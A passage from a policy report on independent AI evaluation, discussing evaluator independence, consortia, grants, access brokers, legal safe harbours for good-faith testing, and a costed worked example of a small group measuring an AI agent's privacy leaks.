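| External | External | A joint test in ten languages | None |
| External | External | Two medical studies led from the US and Spain | Not assessed |

Evaluators who controlled a test's design but not its infrastructure were never more than partly independent. For example, African researchers designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness, but they used free credits from OpenAI, whose models they were testing, and several of their co-authors worked there.

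Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also apply one of their coding rules inconsistently. Under that rule, credits from a provider give an evaluator partial control. They followed it for Lelapa AI but rated infrastructure as external for three other projects that used credits. This doesn't change the main finding, since all four projects had partial independence.

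The two most independent projects were inexpensive. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, which a foundation paid for. The South African team behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. But both worked with models they could run themselves, which an evaluator of ChatGPT or Claude cannot do, however much money it has.

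### Who ran the joint tests

To find out whether the pattern came only from scarce resources in Africa, Adan and colleagues also examined the three joint testing exercises published by the international network of government institutes. They made 29 records, one for each institute's role in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the third exercise, Singapore ran the tasks Kenya had written.

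Canada has no documented model runs either, so national wealth cannot fully explain how the participants divided the work. Canada may have chosen its role, and the published reports may omit some of what participants did.

In the third exercise, automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the grading model. Disagreement was usually worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the participants best placed to notice such mistakes had the least control over the tools. That probably made the mistakes harder to fix, but it may not have caused them. In the second exercise, the grader disagreed with people most often on Japanese (18.9%), even though Japan had helped lead that exercise.

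### Lighter rules and narrower approval

Kalkar and colleagues want official requirements to grow with an evaluator's size. A small evaluator could document its quality control with detailed written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, and would not need a compliance department.

This need not weaken assurance, because a department's main job is to make sure people follow the protocols, and in a team of three an inspector can check that directly. Lowering the standard of evidence, for example by accepting tests with fewer tasks, would weaken assurance. A small team also has fewer people to catch each other's mistakes. It could make up for this by having an outsider mark a sample of its results, which would cost far less than hiring another employee.

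Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators only for defined kinds of work. This would also help small teams, which could qualify in the one field they know. The requirements there could be as strict as those for a large firm.

Narrow approval leaves out anyone who studies a danger that has no category yet. Small evaluators may be the first to investigate such a danger, and they would have to do so without official recognition. Neither change helps a group that cannot get access to the system it wants to test.

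### Consortia

Several small evaluators could share a job that none could do alone. Kalkar and colleagues would allow this if one organisation remained accountable for the whole evaluation. For example, a statistician, a group of nurses and a software team could test a medical chatbot together, and the customer would know whom to hold responsible for a mistake.

The joint government tests suggest that a consortium's lead may keep control of the models, scoring and analysis while its partners supply tasks and translations. The consortium's report would then reflect one organisation's judgement despite carrying several names.

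Adan and colleagues suggest conditions that would prevent this. Each participant should run the evaluation of at least one kind of harm or task, including the scoring, and have direct access to the model. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. The lead may dislike being accountable for a report that a partner can publicly contradict, but readers will learn more from an open disagreement than from a compromise.

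Consortia still leave out evaluators whom no potential lead has heard of. A public list of approved specialists would help.

### Grants and shared reviewers

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that would set aside money for new evaluators. The grants would pay for proficiency tests, training and reusable methods. The people awarding the grants would not decide who gets approval or contracts. This would reduce the temptation to favour an evaluator just because the fund had already invested in it.

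These grants would be temporary, and all twelve African projects already ran on temporary resources. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources. Applying for grants leaves a small team less time for testing, and when a one-year grant ends, there may be nobody to run a good test on the next model. Adan and colleagues therefore want funding that lasts several years.

Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend grants and computing resources for researchers who develop evaluations, but warn that funders may not know enough about the work to judge its quality. They think this support may be needed for only two to four years, until the market is stronger. That timeline seems optimistic for tests that serve the public but have no paying customer.

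Shared reviewers would help groups that cannot find experts willing to read their work. The closest proposal from Kalkar and colleagues is a panel of approved evaluators to examine disputed findings. An independent administrator would choose the panel, and the pooled fund would pay it. The panel would not help an unapproved evaluator whose findings nobody disputes.

A pool open to everyone would need a lot of labour. If small evaluators published 100 reports a year and each report needed two reviewers for two days, the pool would have to supply 400 days of work, or four days from each of 100 experts. The organisers would also have to recruit reviewers from outside the usual circle. If used well, a pool could give a small evaluator stronger assurance than reviewers it chose itself.

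### Access brokers

Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, nonprofits or public bodies decide who gets access to AI models for research. A developer would give each broker its own API keys, and the broker would approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing power and credits with researchers, could test this arrangement with AI models.

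For the most serious risks, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a stronger measure: a government institute would negotiate access on an evaluator's behalf, and could see whether the contract was fair. A developer has more reason to answer a government than to answer three evaluators it doesn't know.

A broker's judgement replaces the developer's, which should reduce favouritism. But a university that is liable for misuse may prefer its own staff, or turn down tests that could embarrass it. People without an affiliation could be excluded again. Longpre and colleagues also warn that developers might work with only a few brokers or exclude the most critical ones. The best protection would be several brokers with published criteria and a right of appeal.

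### Legal protection for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal one and a technical one. The legal one would commit a company not to sue people who do good-faith research and report flaws responsibly. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The technical one would commit the company to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal and to restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

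Neither a promise not to sue researchers nor a promise not to suspend their accounts works well alone. A researcher protected only from lawsuits can still lose the account needed for the test, and one protected only from suspension may be afraid to publish. Longpre and colleagues add that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, or it could withdraw the protection after an embarrassing result.

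Longpre and colleagues say that protection depends on how people behave, and that anyone who breaks the law or the rules loses it. This is their answer to critics, who can reasonably worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. A company's promise covers only civil lawsuits. It cannot stop a prosecutor, and some tests, such as asking an image generator for illegal pictures, may themselves be crimes.

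Progress since 2024 has been uneven. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, though the scope was unclear. Later that year, the US Copyright Office rejected a request for an exemption for AI research, largely because the obstacles came from companies' own controls rather than copyright law. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

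HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outsiders who look for security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests, and they agree to waive some restrictive terms and support researchers if someone else sues. Adoption is voluntary and open to HackerOne's customers. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a group testing a shop's chatbot might need permission from both the shop and the developer of the underlying model. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer but did not name any adopters.

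Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbour into the contract for an embedded evaluation. This would protect evaluators invited by the developer, who already have the most access, but not outsiders. The EU code's promise not to retaliate covers more evaluators, though it binds only developers that sign it.

Legal protection has come more slowly for safety research than for security research. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. At a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that laws should also explicitly cover research on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. That change would directly benefit a small group testing a chatbot for racial bias.

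Legal protection is the only one of these proposals that would help a group with no sponsor, approval or contacts, and it would cost developers little. It does not fund tests or make them more accurate.

### An invented three-person group

Suppose three people want to know whether an AI agent leaks private information from a user's files. They write 200 tasks and run each once through an API open to any paying customer. The agent fails 60 of them, or 30%. Computing costs $2 a task, or $400 in total.

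The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. This assumes the tasks are independent. If the group wrote ten variations on each of 20 office scenarios, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the 200 tasks would provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 19% to 41%.

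The table shows what five checks would do for this result. The prices are invented, but they are realistic enough to compare.

| Check | What it adds | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Readers can see who might want the agent to fail | A day's work | That the list is complete, or that the result is right |
| Open data | Anyone can mark the answers again | A week's work | That anyone has done so |
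| Outside rerun | Evidence that the result does not depend on one team | $400 for computing and $2,000 for labour | That the tasks measure leaks in real use |
| Two named reviewers | Expert criticism of the design and conclusions | $4,000 for two days each | That they found every serious error |
| Accreditation | Evidence that the group works carefully in general | $12,000 in fees and two months of one person's time | That this result is right |

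If one of the three had recently applied for a job at a rival developer, for example, disclosing it might lead readers to look more closely at how the group decided what counted as a leak. Readers would still have to take the group's word that it had no other ties.

Open data would let them do that. Suppose the group's automatic grader catches every real leak but also marks one in ten safe answers as a leak. A true failure rate of 22% would then look like 30%. The true rate would lie outside the confidence interval, which accounts only for chance and not for grading errors. Anyone who read the transcripts could find the mistake. The group should invent the private information in its tasks so that it can publish them safely, and withhold some tasks for testing later models.

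If the tasks were independent and the rerun used a fresh set of the same kind, the two failure rates could differ by up to about nine points by chance. A rerun of the same 200 tasks should usually come closer. If the second team gets 12%, the first may have made a mistake, or the developer may have changed the model between the two runs. The two teams should compare their results task by task, and the second should mark the answers with its own grader so that it doesn't repeat any grading error the first team made.

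The two reviewers may notice problems that a rerun cannot reveal, such as tasks that assume files are stored in a way nobody would store them. In the medical trials of peer review, reviewers found about 29% of major errors. If these two each did as well and worked independently, together they would find about half.

Accreditation would cost the group nearly a tenth of its first-year budget of $300,000, counting the employee's time. The fees come to $2,000 a report if the group publishes six reports a year, and $6,000 if it publishes two. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between new models at leading developers. If accreditation takes eight months, the tested model could be four releases old by the time the group is accredited, so accreditation would help the group's next report more than this one.
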